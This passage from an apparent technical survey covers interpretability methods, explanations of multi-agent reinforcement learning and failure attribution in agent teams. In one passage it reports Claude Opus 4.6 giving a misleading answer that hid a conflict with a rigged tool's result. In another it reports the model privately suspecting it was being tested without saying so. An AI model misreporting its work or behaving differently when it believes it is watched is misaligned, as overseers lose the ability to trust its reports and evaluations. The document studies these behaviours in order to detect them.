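Before the main training, both models learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote while imagining what a language model would be processing. Without this stage, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. The two models then train together, and the verbaliser earns more reward the closer the rebuilt activation h′ is to the original h. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

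FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − h′‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing this average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good reconstruction shows that the description contains much of the information in the activation, in a form the reconstructor can use. It doesn't show that each sentence is true, because the two models could in principle develop a private code. In tests for such a code, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

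Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that individual claims in the descriptions were often false. For a prompt about a man grabbing a carrot, the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. A description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Such errors remained about as common throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several nearby points in the text. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to identify individual errors.

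Claims about what the model was thinking are much harder to check than claims about the prompt, which people can simply read. The researchers therefore edited some descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes in the model's activity. The carrot prompt was the first line of a couplet, which the model normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". When they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, and altered related words to match, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the descriptions can capture information that affects the output, but a description of an unedited activation doesn't reveal which parts the model used.

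The method also helped explain a misleading report by an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result. The execution trace would have shown the conflict, but not where 491 came from.

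The descriptions can also reveal suspicions that a model doesn't mention. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, they indicated in 16% of cases that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote this, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe the model's belief, but the measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the internal pattern associated with being tested. One suspicious description among 50 sampled points was enough for a case to count, so the measure is better for comparing situations than for estimating how often the model believes it is being tested.

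The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, and the compute this takes limits routine use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbaliser could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming important findings in other ways.

### Training models to give faithful explanations

Researchers have also tried to make models' ordinary explanations more faithful. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model must choose whether the motive was to help or to take credit. Adding "secretly" might change its answer. Training rewarded the model for mentioning the inserted words in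 its explanation when they had changed the answer, and for leaving them out when they hadn't.

The researchers scored the results by the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose 20 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the explanations mention 15 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80. The correlation is then

(15 × 70 − 10 × 5) / √(25 × 75 × 20 × 80) ≈ 0.58

A model that mentioned every insertion, or none of them, would score zero. Training raised the scores of two 8-billion-parameter models from near zero to as high as 0.664, and 0.691 on a set of questions they had not trained on.

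When Cheah and colleagues instead trained the models to answer yes or no to whether an insertion had affected them, the yes-or-no answers became much more accurate, but the models' explanations still rarely mentioned the insertions that mattered. The gain in accuracy also transferred poorly between kinds of insertion. After training on random words, Llama improved somewhat on phrases expressing a user's opinion, but Qwen did not. Training on opinion phrases didn't help either model with random words.

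Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied a similar idea to reasoning traces. They rewarded a trace if another model could use it to predict the answer to a changed question. When a trace failed, a language model rewrote it to be more faithful, and they kept the new version only if it led to a correct prediction. Training with these rewrites was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

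In tests with added cues, such as a professor's opinion, the method improved detection of the cues' influence by 35 points on a score that also penalises false alarms. This improvement didn't carry over to cues against an answer rather than for one. For more general changes to a question, the accuracy of predictions rose by only 2 points. The method discourages a model from hiding that it followed a cue, but not from following it.

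Both methods reward explanations for matching the model's behaviour, so they would probably not have corrected Claude's explanation of its addition. Claude said that it carried the 1, which leads to the right predictions for other sums and so would earn the reward. Li and colleagues' training could in principle correct such an error, because some of its examples come from experiments on the network's internals, but researchers would first have to find out how the model really does the sum.

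## Explaining what a team of agents did together

A supervisor may want to know how a team of robots divided up its work, which robots helped each other and which tasks had to wait for others. Explaining each robot's actions separately doesn't answer these questions, because the answers depend on how the robots' actions relate to each other.

Separate explanations can also be wrong when combined. Suppose two robots cross a warehouse that has three aisles, each too narrow for both robots, and the supervisor records which aisles they take.

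| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | Left | 20% |
| Middle | Right | 20% |
| Left | Middle | 20% |
| Right | Middle | 20% |
| Left | Right | 10% |
| Right | Left | 10% |

Each robot takes the middle aisle in 40% of runs and each of the two side aisles in 30%. A summary of each robot's most likely route would therefore show both robots taking the middle aisle, although they never do so in the same run.

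### Central and decentralised teams

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn from rewards in a shared environment. Some teams have one central policy, which takes every agent's state as input and outputs an action for each. An explanation method can treat such a team as a single agent with a very large number of states and actions.

In a decentralised team, each agent has its own policy and log, and observes only part of the environment, such as the neighbouring squares of a grid. If the logs have no common clock, they may not show whether robot 1 finished its first task before robot 3 did.

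### Summaries of a central policy

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) summarises a central policy from recorded runs. A user first chooses yes-or-no features, such as whether an agent has detected or completed a task. The method groups the team's joint states by these features and counts how often each group leads to another, much as in Topin and Veloso's graphs for a single agent.

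It then looks for the most probable path from the start to the goal. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The method gives a step with probability p a length of −log p, which turns the product into a sum, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find this path.

In one example, a drone and two ground vehicles had three tasks. The grouped record had 63 states and 577 transitions, but the summary was a chart with three columns. It showed the drone and one ground vehicle rescuing a victim, then the two ground vehicles removing an obstacle, and finally the drone putting out a fire. Every step in such a chart occurred in at least one run, but the full sequence may combine steps from different runs.

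The method also answers "when", "why not" and "what" questions. It builds on Hayes and Shah's method, which uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm to find a short rule. Without changes, that method produced the rule that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and the first ground vehicle either doesn't detect the fire or doesn't detect the obstacle. This rule includes the fire and the obstacle, which are irrelevant, and leaves out that the drone needs a ground vehicle's help.

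Boggess and colleagues therefore filter out irrelevant agents and features, and count only cases in which all the agents needed for a task act together. The program answered a "when" question about 19 warehouse robots in about four seconds with these filters, but had not finished after an hour without them. However, people supply the filters, including the rule that a rescue needs a drone and a ground vehicle, so that part of the answer restates what the researchers already knew about the task rather than something the method discovered about the policy.

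In a study, 116 people answered an average of 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with animations of the same path. They got an average of 5.2 of 6 right with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. They rated the filtered answers higher on all seven measures, including satisfaction and trust, but rated the charts significantly higher than the animations only for completeness.

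People may also ask why a team didn't follow a different plan. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) describe a program that lets a user propose an order of tasks, then searches the grouped record for a path that matches it. If there is none, the program reruns the policy from the states that came closest, in case the original runs missed something. If it still finds no match, it explains the first problem in the plan, corrects it and searches again until it has explained every problem.

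For example, a user might propose that robots I and II remove an obstacle before anyone fights the fire, and that robot I then rescues the victim alone. The explanation is that the robots must fight the fire before removing the obstacle, and that robot I needs robot III's help with the rescue. "Must" and "needs" describe what the policy did in the sampled runs, so another policy might be able to remove the obstacle first.

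In a study with 88 people, participants used such explanations to judge whether a new plan would work. They got 3.1 of 4 questions right, compared with 0.6 when the explanations came from an adapted single-agent method. That method explained only the first problem with each plan, and in the published example nobody could have answered the question without knowing the second problem. The study therefore shows that the extra information was useful, but only against a weak baseline.

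### Merging separate logs

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) extended this work to agents with separate logs. The earlier studies had trained their agents with SEAC, an algorithm that uses information from the whole team during training but gives each agent a policy that needs only its own observations. The 2026 study also used SEAC, along with an algorithm that trains each agent independently. The main change for the explanation method is therefore that it no longer has a joint record of what all the agents were doing at each moment.

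The method uses rewards and changes of state to extract the sequence of tasks in each agent's log. It then merges the sequences into a Hasse diagram, in which an arrow from one task to another means that the first came earlier. Suppose three warehouse robots have four tasks:

- **A:** fetch a crate
- **B:** open the loading door
- **C:** lift the crate onto a truck, which takes two robots
- **D:** sweep an aisle

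Robot 1 does A then C, robot 2 does B then C, and robot 3 does D. The algorithm builds the diagram in four steps:

1. From robot 1's log, it draws start → A → C and labels both tasks with robot 1.
2. From robot 2's log, it draws start → B. C is already in the diagram, so it adds robot 2 to C's label and draws B → C.
3. From robot 3's log, it draws start → D.
4. It removes any arrow that the others make redundant. There are none here. If a fourth robot had helped with C and done nothing else, the algorithm would have drawn start → C and then removed it, because start → A → C already shows that order.

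In the finished diagram, separate arrows from A and B meet at C, and D is on its own branch. A and B both came before C, but their order is unknown, and D could have happened at any time. The method can join the two logs at C because it assumes that robots finish a shared task at the same moment.

### Must and may

To answer "When do robots 1 and 2 do C?", the method finds C in the diagram and checks which other tasks have a path to or from it. A and B have paths to C, so their order relative to C is known. D has no path in either direction, so the method marks D's order as uncertain.

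It then describes each point in the diagram by which tasks are complete, and treats uncertain tasks as complete so that it doesn't overlook a possible condition. With the digits standing for A, B and D, the entry for C is 111. Suppose the Quine-McCluskey algorithm treats every other combination as a case where C doesn't happen. It then can't remove any of the three conditions, and a template turns them into an answer:

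*For robots 1 and 2 to complete C, A and B must be completed. D may need to be completed.*

The full answer also states that robot 1 and robot 2 must both take part in C, which is how the cooperation appears.

The method answers "why not" questions in a similar way. If the supervisor asks why the robots don't do C when only A is complete, it compares that situation with the successful one. B is missing, so the answer is that B must be completed first, and D may need to be. For "What happens after A?", the method lists tasks that directly follow A as certain and tasks with no known order relative to A as possible. In this example, C is certain, and B and D are possible.

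In this example, "must" means only that A came before C in the recorded run. The robots might have been able to load a different crate without doing A. If robot 1 always fetches the crate first, testing whether it has to would require rerunning the situation with changes, as AXIS does.

"May" combines two kinds of uncertainty, because the logs don't show whether D came before C or whether C depends on D. A shared clock would establish the order but not the dependence. For example, sweeping an aisle probably has nothing to do with loading a truck, even if it always happens first.

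### What the proof covers

Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct and complete for a single run. Correct means that no path puts an agent's tasks in a different order from that agent's log, and complete means that each agent's whole sequence appears along some path. This holds because the algorithm adds an arrow only when one task directly follows another in some log, and removes one only when another path preserves the same order.

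The diagram is faithful to the record of what the agents did, but that doesn't make it faithful to their reasons. It would be the same whether Robot 1 fetched the crate first because loading required it or because it always starts at the nearest shelf.

The algorithm also creates only one point for each task, so repeated tasks need separate names. If a robot delivered a parcel, recharged and then delivered another, using the same name for both deliveries would create a loop in the diagram, which could no longer show which task came first.

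### How large the explanations were

The researchers compared their diagrams with graphs that summarised each agent separately. The table shows the largest team they tested in each environment, trained with SEAC.

| Environment | Agents | Tasks | Points in the diagram | Points in the separate graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 |
| Food collection | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 |
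| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 |
| Doors opened by pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 |

The difference is less impressive than it looks. A diagram always has one point for each task and one for the start, and it covers only one run, while the separate graphs cover all 100. In search and rescue, all 100 runs had different diagrams, so showing them all would take 800 points.

This variety also makes it hard to choose one diagram to represent the team. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram, but in search and rescue none occurred more than once. They note that the 100 diagrams had only six different numbers of arrows, but two diagrams with the same number of arrows can describe different orders of work.

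The answers to "when" questions were also shorter than those from the separate graphs. In search and rescue, the answer had 9 certain conditions and 2 uncertain ones, while the separate graphs gave 54, all presented as certain. For the food collectors, the answer had 13 certain conditions and 11 uncertain ones, while the separate graphs gave 104.

In the warehouse, all 153 conditions were uncertain. The researchers attribute this to the robots working very independently of each other's timing. The diagrams are consistent with this. They averaged 20 points and 19 arrows, so each task had only one arrow leading to it, and different robots' sequences rarely or never met at a shared task. The separate graphs showed 267 conditions as certain, which was probably misleading, but a supervisor can do little with a list of 153 conditions that may matter.

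### Two small user studies

In the first study, 20 people used both kinds of summary to answer questions such as which robots were most likely to do a task and whether one task always came before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs. The graphs highlighted each agent's most likely sequence, and the researchers point out that these sequences may not match what the team is most likely to do together, as with the robots in the aisles.

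People rated the new summaries significantly higher for completeness but not for understanding, satisfaction, trust or the other three measures, although they had learned their scores before giving the ratings. The researchers suggest that people may have found the flowchart style of the separate graphs more familiar. For each of the three most frequent plans, participants saw a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of ordering rules, but not the Hasse diagrams.

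In the second study, 21 people answered questions using the "must" and "may" explanations or explanations from the separate graphs. They did significantly better with the "must" and "may" explanations on all three types of question, and rated them higher on all seven measures. Response times were similar.

Some of these questions closely matched the explanations. In one example, the explanation listed two tasks that would come next and one that might, and participants had to select every task that could come next. The comparison method never listed uncertain tasks, so its users had to guess them. The study shows that people can use "may" correctly, but gives little evidence about whether they understood the policies any better.

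### Extracting a team's strategy

A list of tasks suits rescue robots, but in a battle the strategy may lie in how the agents move. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) condensed a 254-step game of StarCraft II, won by a team of four tanks, into a timetable of 26 entries, such as "steps 9 to 16: move east". The paper tested its timetables only by surveying how clear, useful and satisfying people found them.

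Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, added a stronger test. Their method records 1,000 games and uses a memory network to group similar events and similar games. It then divides the games into short time intervals, finds the typical actions in each, keeps those that at least two agents took, and merges repeated entries. For a battle between four tanks and four enemies, the result was:

| Steps | Actions | Interpretation |
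|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | West | Move away from the enemies |
| 4–6 | South and north | Spread out |
| 7–9 | West | Move away again |
| 10–12 | East | Advance |
| 13–30 | Attack enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn | Concentrate fire |

The researchers then made the tanks follow the timetable instead of their trained policy. The tanks won 93.2% of games, compared with 93.7% under the policy. Changing one of the two directions in which the tanks spread out reduced the win rate to 88.1%, and stopping them from spreading out at all reduced it to 19.8%. This is good evidence that spreading out helps the team win, which viewers' ratings could not have established.

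The replay test is weaker evidence about how the policy makes decisions. The timetable sets the tanks' actions at each step regardless of what they observe, and it works because the battle varies little from game to game. Unlike the timetable, the trained policy might respond if an enemy appeared somewhere new. The researchers also extracted strategies for tasks with much more randomness, such as balancing a ball on a shared platform, but they report the replay test only for the short battle.

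The timetable includes an action only if at least two agents take it, so it also leaves out some kinds of teamwork. If one tank acted as bait while the other three attacked, the timetable would contain only the attack.

In a survey, 31 people gave the explanations median ratings between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. One statement they rated was that the explanation contained accurate information, but they could check this only against the video, not against the policy.

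### Which messages mattered

Some teams coordinate by sending messages through a graph neural network, in which the agents are points joined by communication links. An agent combines the messages it receives, giving each one an attention weight. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) tests three methods for finding the links that most affect the agents' actions. GraphMask keeps or drops each link, GNNExplainer learns a weight for each link, and AttentionExplainer uses the network's own attention weights.

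Unlike the task diagrams and timetables, these explanations concern the network's computation, and the researchers tested them by changing its links. Let F(G) be the network's output with all its links, F(S) the output with only the links in the explanation, and F(G∖S) the output with those links removed. The score is

Fid_Δ = |F(G) − F(G∖S)| − |F(G) − F(S)|

The first term is large if the chosen links are necessary, and the second is small if they are sufficient. Suppose a robot's speed is 1.0 with all links, 0.3 without the chosen ones and 0.9 with only the chosen ones. The first term is then 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, the second is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the score is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

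The tests used teams of three to five simulated robots that could not sense each other and had to rely on messages. GNNExplainer scored best at first and GraphMask worst. The researchers then added a penalty during training for spreading attention widely, measured by its entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

With four links, equal weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.17. After this training, AttentionExplainer became the best method on all three tasks. Performance changed little overall, but in a task where robots had to pass through a narrow gap, teams of three collided less often and teams of four more often.

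The penalty produces a different policy that is easier to explain, so it doesn't help with a team that is already trained. The explanations show which links mattered but not what the messages contained. A supervisor could learn that robot 1 depended on robot 2's message but not whether the message was about the loading door.

### Readable teams and conflicting expectations

Designers can also build teams to be easier to interpret from the start. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) train agents to calculate their action values from a small set of learned concepts. Each concept gets one weight for its relevance to the overall situation and another for how it combines with other agents' concepts. The agents performed well in StarCraft and other tests. The weights are part of the calculation, as in reward decomposition, but people still have to work out what each concept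 means.

In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) instead train decision trees for the agents and coordinate the training based on the whole team's expected performance. An engineer can follow the exact path through a tree that led to each agent's action, but would still have to combine several trees to see how the team works together.

When agents keep separate action values, comparing them can show where coordination might fail. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reason that agents with a shared reward should expect roughly the same total. If one agent's best action has a value of 100 and another's has a value of 20, at least one of those values is probably wrong. Their method tests starting states where this gap is large, and in most of the settings they tried, it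 found more failures than random or genetic search alone.

A gap doesn't show which agent is wrong or why, and agents that observe different things may have good reason to expect different rewards. The researchers also counted any run with an unusually low reward as a failure, so some of the failures may have come from one agent acting badly rather than from poor coordination.

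## Dividing credit and blame among the members of a group

A summary of a team's work shows which agents did which tasks, but not how much each one contributed. A supervisor may need to know this to decide which robot to repair first, or which agent to change after a failure. Two standard methods for measuring contribution can give very different answers for the same team.

### Two ways to divide the same reward

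Suppose robot A can steer a heavy trolley but needs robot B or C to push it. A with B, A with C, and all three together each earn 6 points. Every other group earns 0.

One method, called leave-one-out, removes a single robot and measures how much less the team earns. The team earns nothing without A, so A's contribution is 6. A and C still earn 6 without B, so B's contribution is 0. C's contribution is 0 for the same reason.

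The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average amount a robot adds over every order in which the robots could join the team:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of robots, S is a group that doesn't include robot i, and v(S) is the reward that group earns. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is what robot i adds by joining S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all joining orders in which the robots in S, and no others, join before i. The sum is over every possible S.

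Three robots can join in six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The answers differ because B and C can replace each other. Leave-one-out always removes B while C is still in place, so B seems to contribute nothing. The Shapley value also counts the order in which B joins A before C arrives, and in that order B makes the delivery possible.

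Leave-one-out suits a supervisor who wants to know what the team would lose if B broke down today. The Shapley value is better for dividing up the 6 points, because the shares add up to the team's reward as long as a team with no members earns nothing. Leave-one-out contributions may not add up to the reward. If the team had only A and B, removing either would reduce the reward by 6 points, so their contributions would total 12.

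Using the wrong numbers can lead to bad decisions about which members to keep. A supervisor who saw 0 for both B and C might retire them both, leaving A unable to deliver anything. A supervisor who saw a Shapley value of 1 for B might keep it to avoid losing a point, although retiring B alone would not lower the group's score.

### What an absent agent does

Leaving a robot out of the trolley example is straightforward. Removing an agent from a learned team can be harder, because the other agents' networks may take information about it as input. Researchers often leave the agent in place and replace its actions, so they have to decide what it does instead.

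This decision affects both methods. Suppose that an absent robot blocks half of the deliveries if it moves at random, and that the most common action in the team's log is pushing. The table gives the results for A, B and C in that order.

| What an absent robot does | Shapley values | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out of the way | 4, 1, 1 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Moves at random | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 6, 3, 3 |
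| Takes the most common action | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 |

If an absent robot's replacement moves at random, B gets credit partly for not being in the way. If the replacement takes the most common action, it still pushes the trolley when B is absent, so B gets no credit for pushing. A's replacement also pushes, but then nobody steers. An agent's contribution therefore always depends on what replaces it, and the numbers mean little unless the researchers say which replacement they used.

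Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, compared three replacements: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. They used Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples but must leave some on each tree so that more can grow. Values based on doing nothing differed from those based on copying a teammate by 73.1 points on average. The six agents together earned about 450 points, an average of 75 each, so the choice of replacement could change an agent's value by almost as much as the average agent earned.

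Heuillet and colleagues recommend having the agent do nothing, because agents that act at random disrupt the game by stripping trees or hitting the edge of the map. This makes sense for Harvest but not for every task. For example, a motionless robot could block a warehouse door, and its teammates may never have learned to work around one.

### Contributions in learned teams

Calculating exact Shapley values requires knowing the reward of every possible group. The number of groups doubles with each extra agent, and each group has to play many times because the game includes random events. Heuillet and colleagues therefore estimated the values by repeatedly picking a random group for each agent, running the game with and without that agent, and averaging the differences in reward. With 1,000 repetitions, this took about ten hours for five agents on a six-core processor.

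They first tested the estimates on a game in which three predators chase a faster prey and share the reward for catching it. When the predators had the same speed, the estimates differed by about 5% on average from values calculated using every group. The predators with higher values also caught the prey more often. When the predators had different speeds, the fastest had the highest value and the slowest the lowest.

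This supports the ranking, but the number of catches is an imperfect measure of contribution, because a predator that cuts off the prey's escape may be essential even if it rarely catches the prey itself.

Harvest provided a better test. One of the six agents had a value close to 0, and the researchers saw it wandering without picking apples. When they removed it completely, the team still earned about 450 points, and the other agents' values hardly changed. This confirms that the agent was unnecessary, but it doesn't test the ranking of the other five.

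Heuillet and colleagues point out that their values are averages over many games and so cannot explain a single game or action. In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues instead score each agent at every step. Their method, EMAI, treats an agent as important if replacing its actions with random ones would greatly change the team's reward.

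Trying random actions for every agent at every step would take too long, so EMAI trains a second set of agents, called masking agents. Each one observes what one of the original agents observes and decides whether to replace that agent's action with a random one. Training rewards the masking agents for replacing more actions and penalises them for changing the team's total reward. They therefore learn to replace actions that don't matter, and a low probability of replacement indicates that the original agent is important.

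To test the scores, the researchers randomised the actions of the agent that EMAI ranked highest at each step. They compared the effect with that of randomising an agent picked by chance:

RRD = |Rₑ − Rₒ| / |Rᵣ − Rₒ|

Here Rₒ is the team's original reward, Rₑ is its reward when the top-ranked agent acts at random, and Rᵣ is its reward when a randomly chosen agent does. If Rₒ is 20, Rₑ is 15 and Rᵣ is 18, the score is (20 − 15)/(20 − 18) = 2.5. A score below 1 means the ranking did worse than choosing an agent at random.

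EMAI scored between 1.22 and 4.34 on seven tasks and beat three other methods on all of them. On the largest task, a battle with a team of 27 agents, EMAI scored 1.60, while two of the other methods scored below 1. But this test uses the same random actions that EMAI uses to define importance, so it can't show that the agents would matter as much if their actions were replaced in a different way.

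Another experiment avoids this problem by replacing some of the top-ranked agent's actions with actions that had worked in similar situations in high-scoring games. Choosing the agent with EMAI improved the team's reward the most on all seven tasks. In a football task, the reward rose by 1.44 with EMAI and changed by between −0.63 and 0.07 with the other methods.

EMAI could still give odd results for agents that can replace each other. In the trolley team, the masking agents could randomise either B or C, but not both, without stopping the delivery, as long as the randomised robot kept out of the way. Training might settle on randomising B, which would make C look important and B look unnecessary.

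### Finding the agent behind a failure

After a failure, people usually want to know which agent caused it and at which step. Researchers call finding this out failure attribution. A report based on an execution trace can show which requirements an agent never checked, but several agents may have missed the same problem.

The Who&When benchmark (2025) made failure attribution measurable for teams of language-model agents. It contains 184 failed runs on tasks such as answering questions with web searches. Magentic-One, a team with human-designed roles, produced 58 of them, and teams assembled by a program called CaptainAgent produced the other 126. Experts read the logs and labelled the decisive error in each run and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have led to success.

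Early methods prompted a language model to find the error. The model either read the whole log at once, checked one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lists the results for models that did not know the correct answer to the task. The best of the three methods found the right step in 6.9% of the Magentic-One runs and 17.8% of the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 4.2% and 19.1% for random guessing. The models were much better at naming the agent, with best scores of 48.3% and 59.5%.

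Liao, Zhai and colleagues' own method, EMFA, traces the final mistake back to the source of the wrong information. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. It then picks up to four candidate errors and asks a language model whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used the information it received, because knowing where the information came from isn't always enough to assign blame. In one example, a team had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. One agent's code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent read the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and this became the answer. BLADE labels a handoff as a breach if, for example, the agent misread a correct source or accepted a claim without checking it. A final judgement then uses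 these labels and the whole log.

The table includes the best step results for Who&When and several newer benchmarks. An injected failure is one that researchers caused by adding an error to a run.

| Benchmark | Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Natural | EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, CaptainAgent | Natural | BLADE | 66.7% | 54.0% |
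| TraceElephant | Natural | Language model with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Injected | BLADE | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Injected | BLADE | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Injected | BLADE | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| TracerTraj | Includes injected | ASCon | 81.0% | 63.3% |

Much of the progress on Who&When seems to come from better underlying models. When Guo and colleagues gave BLADE's model the whole log with a single question, the model found the right step in 50.0% of the CaptainAgent runs and 24.1% of the Magentic-One runs. Adding BLADE's checks raised these figures to 54.0% and 31.0%. EMFA's lead over BLADE on the Magentic-One runs is about one run out of 58.

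### Natural and injected failures

Natural failures are realistic, but people have to judge what caused them, while the cause of an injected failure is known. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 injected failures. The researchers made each one by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the researchers kept only errors that turned success into failure, so every labeled error has a tested effect on the outcome.

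*AgenTracer* combined injected errors with counterfactual replay to create the TracerTraj dataset, which researchers can use to train models to find errors. One such model, ASCon (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), combines information about each step, the steps around it and the agent that took it. It found the step with the error in 63.3% of TracerTraj's test runs, compared with 32.7% for the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

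These scores don't show that a method would do equally well on natural failures, because an injected error can leave clues. Guo and colleagues found that Who&When Pro's Magentic-One logs contained a record of each instruction as it was before the injection. In 636 of 811 runs, the only event that didn't match its record was the injected error. The researchers removed these records before testing BLADE.

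*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found a simpler clue in another part of the benchmark, in which an agent plays text games. The log had no written reasoning after the injected error, so always choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

BLADE's own labels were also less informative for natural failures. In Who&When Pro's Magentic-One runs, 59.5% of the decisions that BLADE marked as breaches were the decisive error. In Who&When, the figure was 11.9%, compared with 5.2% for unmarked decisions. Longer runs may explain some of the difference. Even on Who&When Pro, BLADE's step accuracy fell from 78.8% for Magentic-One runs with four to seven agent steps to 56.1% for longer ones.

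The position of the labels can also inflate scores. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied a customer-service agent that often stopped before finishing its task. On their data, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that uses only a step's position. By this measure, several published systems still had a clear advantage on some datasets.

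Who&When is also limited because its logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of Who&When's failures from these logs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full inputs, settings and a way to run the system again. Given the full logs and the correct answer to the task, a language model found the right step in 30% of runs, compared with 17% without the inputs and settings. Rerunning the system to check possible causes raised average accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

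### Which error was decisive?

Who&When and TraceElephant also define the responsible step differently. Who&When uses the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. TraceElephant uses the earliest point at which failure became certain, taking into account whether another agent was responsible for catching the mistake.

In this invented example, four agents have to send a warehouse robot to a free loading bay with a charger. The last column gives the team's chance of success after each step, starting from 0.9.

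| Step | Agent | What it does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for a free bay with a charger | 0.9 |
| 2 | Searcher | Misreads the list and reports bay 4, which has no charger | 0.6 |
| 3 | Checker | Approves bay 4 without comparing it with the list | 0 |
| 4 | Driver | Sends the robot to bay 4, where its battery runs out | 0 |

If the searcher had read the list correctly, the robot would have reached a suitable bay. The searcher's misreading is the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure, so the searcher is to blame under Who&When's definition. But the checker could still have caught the mistake at step 3. Failure became certain only when the checker approved the bay, so the checker is to blame under TraceElephant's definition.

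Leave-one-out holds each agent responsible for the whole failure, because correcting either error would have prevented it. The Shapley value splits the blame equally between the two agents, since the failure required both errors. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier method that uses Shapley values to divide blame among language-model agents.

The chance of success offers another way to share the blame. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, write the chance of success after t steps as V(hₜ), where hₜ is the history of the run so far. For a task with an initial chance of success p, step t's share of the blame is

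ρₜ = [V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)] / p

In the warehouse example, the searcher lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.6, so its share of the blame is 0.3/0.9, or one third. The checker lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0, so its share is two thirds. The shares for a failed run always add up to 1. If the checker had been less careful in general, the chance after step 2 would have been lower, and more of the blame would have moved to the searcher.

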